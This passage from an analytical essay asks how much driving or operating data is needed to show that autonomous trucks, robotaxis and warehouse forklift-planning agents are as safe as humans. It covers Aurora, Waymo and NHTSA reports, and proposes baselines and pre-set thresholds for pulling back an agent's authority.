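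By October the total had passed 500,000 miles, according to a company figure reported in Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* Even if the trucks had no collisions of any kind over that distance, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their crash rate at 600 per 100 million miles, about three times the human rate.

Aurora plans to have 200 trucks by the end of 2026. If each drove 150,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 30 million miles a year. It could drive the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that it matches the human crash rate in under three weeks, but would need about nine years to show the same for the death rate. Wide use would therefore soon show whether the trucks match the human crash rate, but the public would have to share the road with them before the result was known.

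Edge Case (2026), a firm that assesses autonomous systems, reviewed Aurora's safety case over three months. It examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself, and concluded that the case is well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained. But Aurora hired the firm, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that he does not select projects or influence reports. The review is better evidence that Aurora's argument is well organized than that its trucks rarely crash.

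### Comparison with human drivers

The driverless taxi company Waymo has much more data. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Even 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths, since human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance.

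Waymo's total mileage is growing quickly. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If the average ride were five miles, Waymo's passengers would travel as far in two days as Aurora's trucks drove in almost a year and a half.

It is hard to compare these cars with human drivers, who don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that the official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, which would raise the true human rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. A company that reports every minor crash will therefore look worse than it is against the official figures. Empty cars bias the comparison the other way. According to Hubbard, nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger,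 and an empty car can't injure its own occupants. The lower injury count is partly a real benefit, since there is no driver to hurt, but it will also make the software seem to drive better than it does.

Driving also has a public crash record. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. These reports give counts rather than rates because they don't include the miles driven without a crash. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation of such reports, states that it makes no safety claims.

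Warehouse agents have no comparable baseline. A company may know how many forklift injuries it had last year, but probably not how many hours the forklifts ran or how often they met people on foot. Nobody publishes an injury rate for forklifts whose tasks are assigned by human planners, so there is no figure to compare an agent's with. A baseline would also differ from site to site, whereas most American drivers face similar lanes, signs and traffic lights.

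A company can make its own baseline by recording emergency stops, encounters between forklifts and people, and blocked exits under the existing planners for three months before the agent arrives. It could then let the agent direct the work on randomly chosen nights and the planners on the others. If the planners' nights averaged 20 emergency stops and the agent's nights averaged 30, the company could tell within a few weeks, without waiting for injuries, that the difference is unlikely to be chance and that the agent is probably making the floor more dangerous.

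The number of emergency stops is an imperfect substitute for the number of injuries. An agent could halve emergency stops by keeping forklifts away from busy crossings, while sending more forklifts round blind corners, where a stop is more likely to come too late. The company should therefore record where each stop happened and how far the forklift was from the person or object it stopped for.

### What a company could know on the first day

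A company could learn a good deal before it lets an agent direct 40 forklifts. It could test the forklifts' ability to stop with 300,000 trials on a rig. It could replay several thousand past decisions and show that serious planning errors are rarer than one in 1,000. Staff could press the stop button during a busy shift and time the result. A hazard analysis would list the dangerous combinations that people had thought of, with a test for each.

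It would still not know the injury rate, except by multiplying the results of tests on separate parts. It also wouldn't know how the pickers will behave after a year, when they have learned that forklifts always stop for them and no longer look before crossing. It couldn't know how forty sites will affect a shared supplier, or which hazards the analysts failed to imagine.

To learn these things without waiting for an accident, the company has to decide in advance what it will count and what result will make it reduce the agent's authority. For example, it might return to human planners if emergency stops rise 30% above the baseline for a week. If managers set the limit after the agent has started saving money, they will find reasons to call a bad week an exception.

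Regulators can also learn about a system's safety after it is in use. In 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the driving system of Avride, another self-driving company, and cited crash reports by number as its grounds. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that adapt as evidence arrives, because they expected some uncertainty to remain with any test method. Warehouse regulators could do something similar only if companies had to report robot accidents along with the hours worked and the version of the control software.

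Companies could also shorten the wait by sharing their records. A robot maker with five customers, each running 1,000 robots on the same software in similar warehouses, could collect 30 million hours in 300 days instead of 1,500. It would have to leave the software unchanged for those 300 days.
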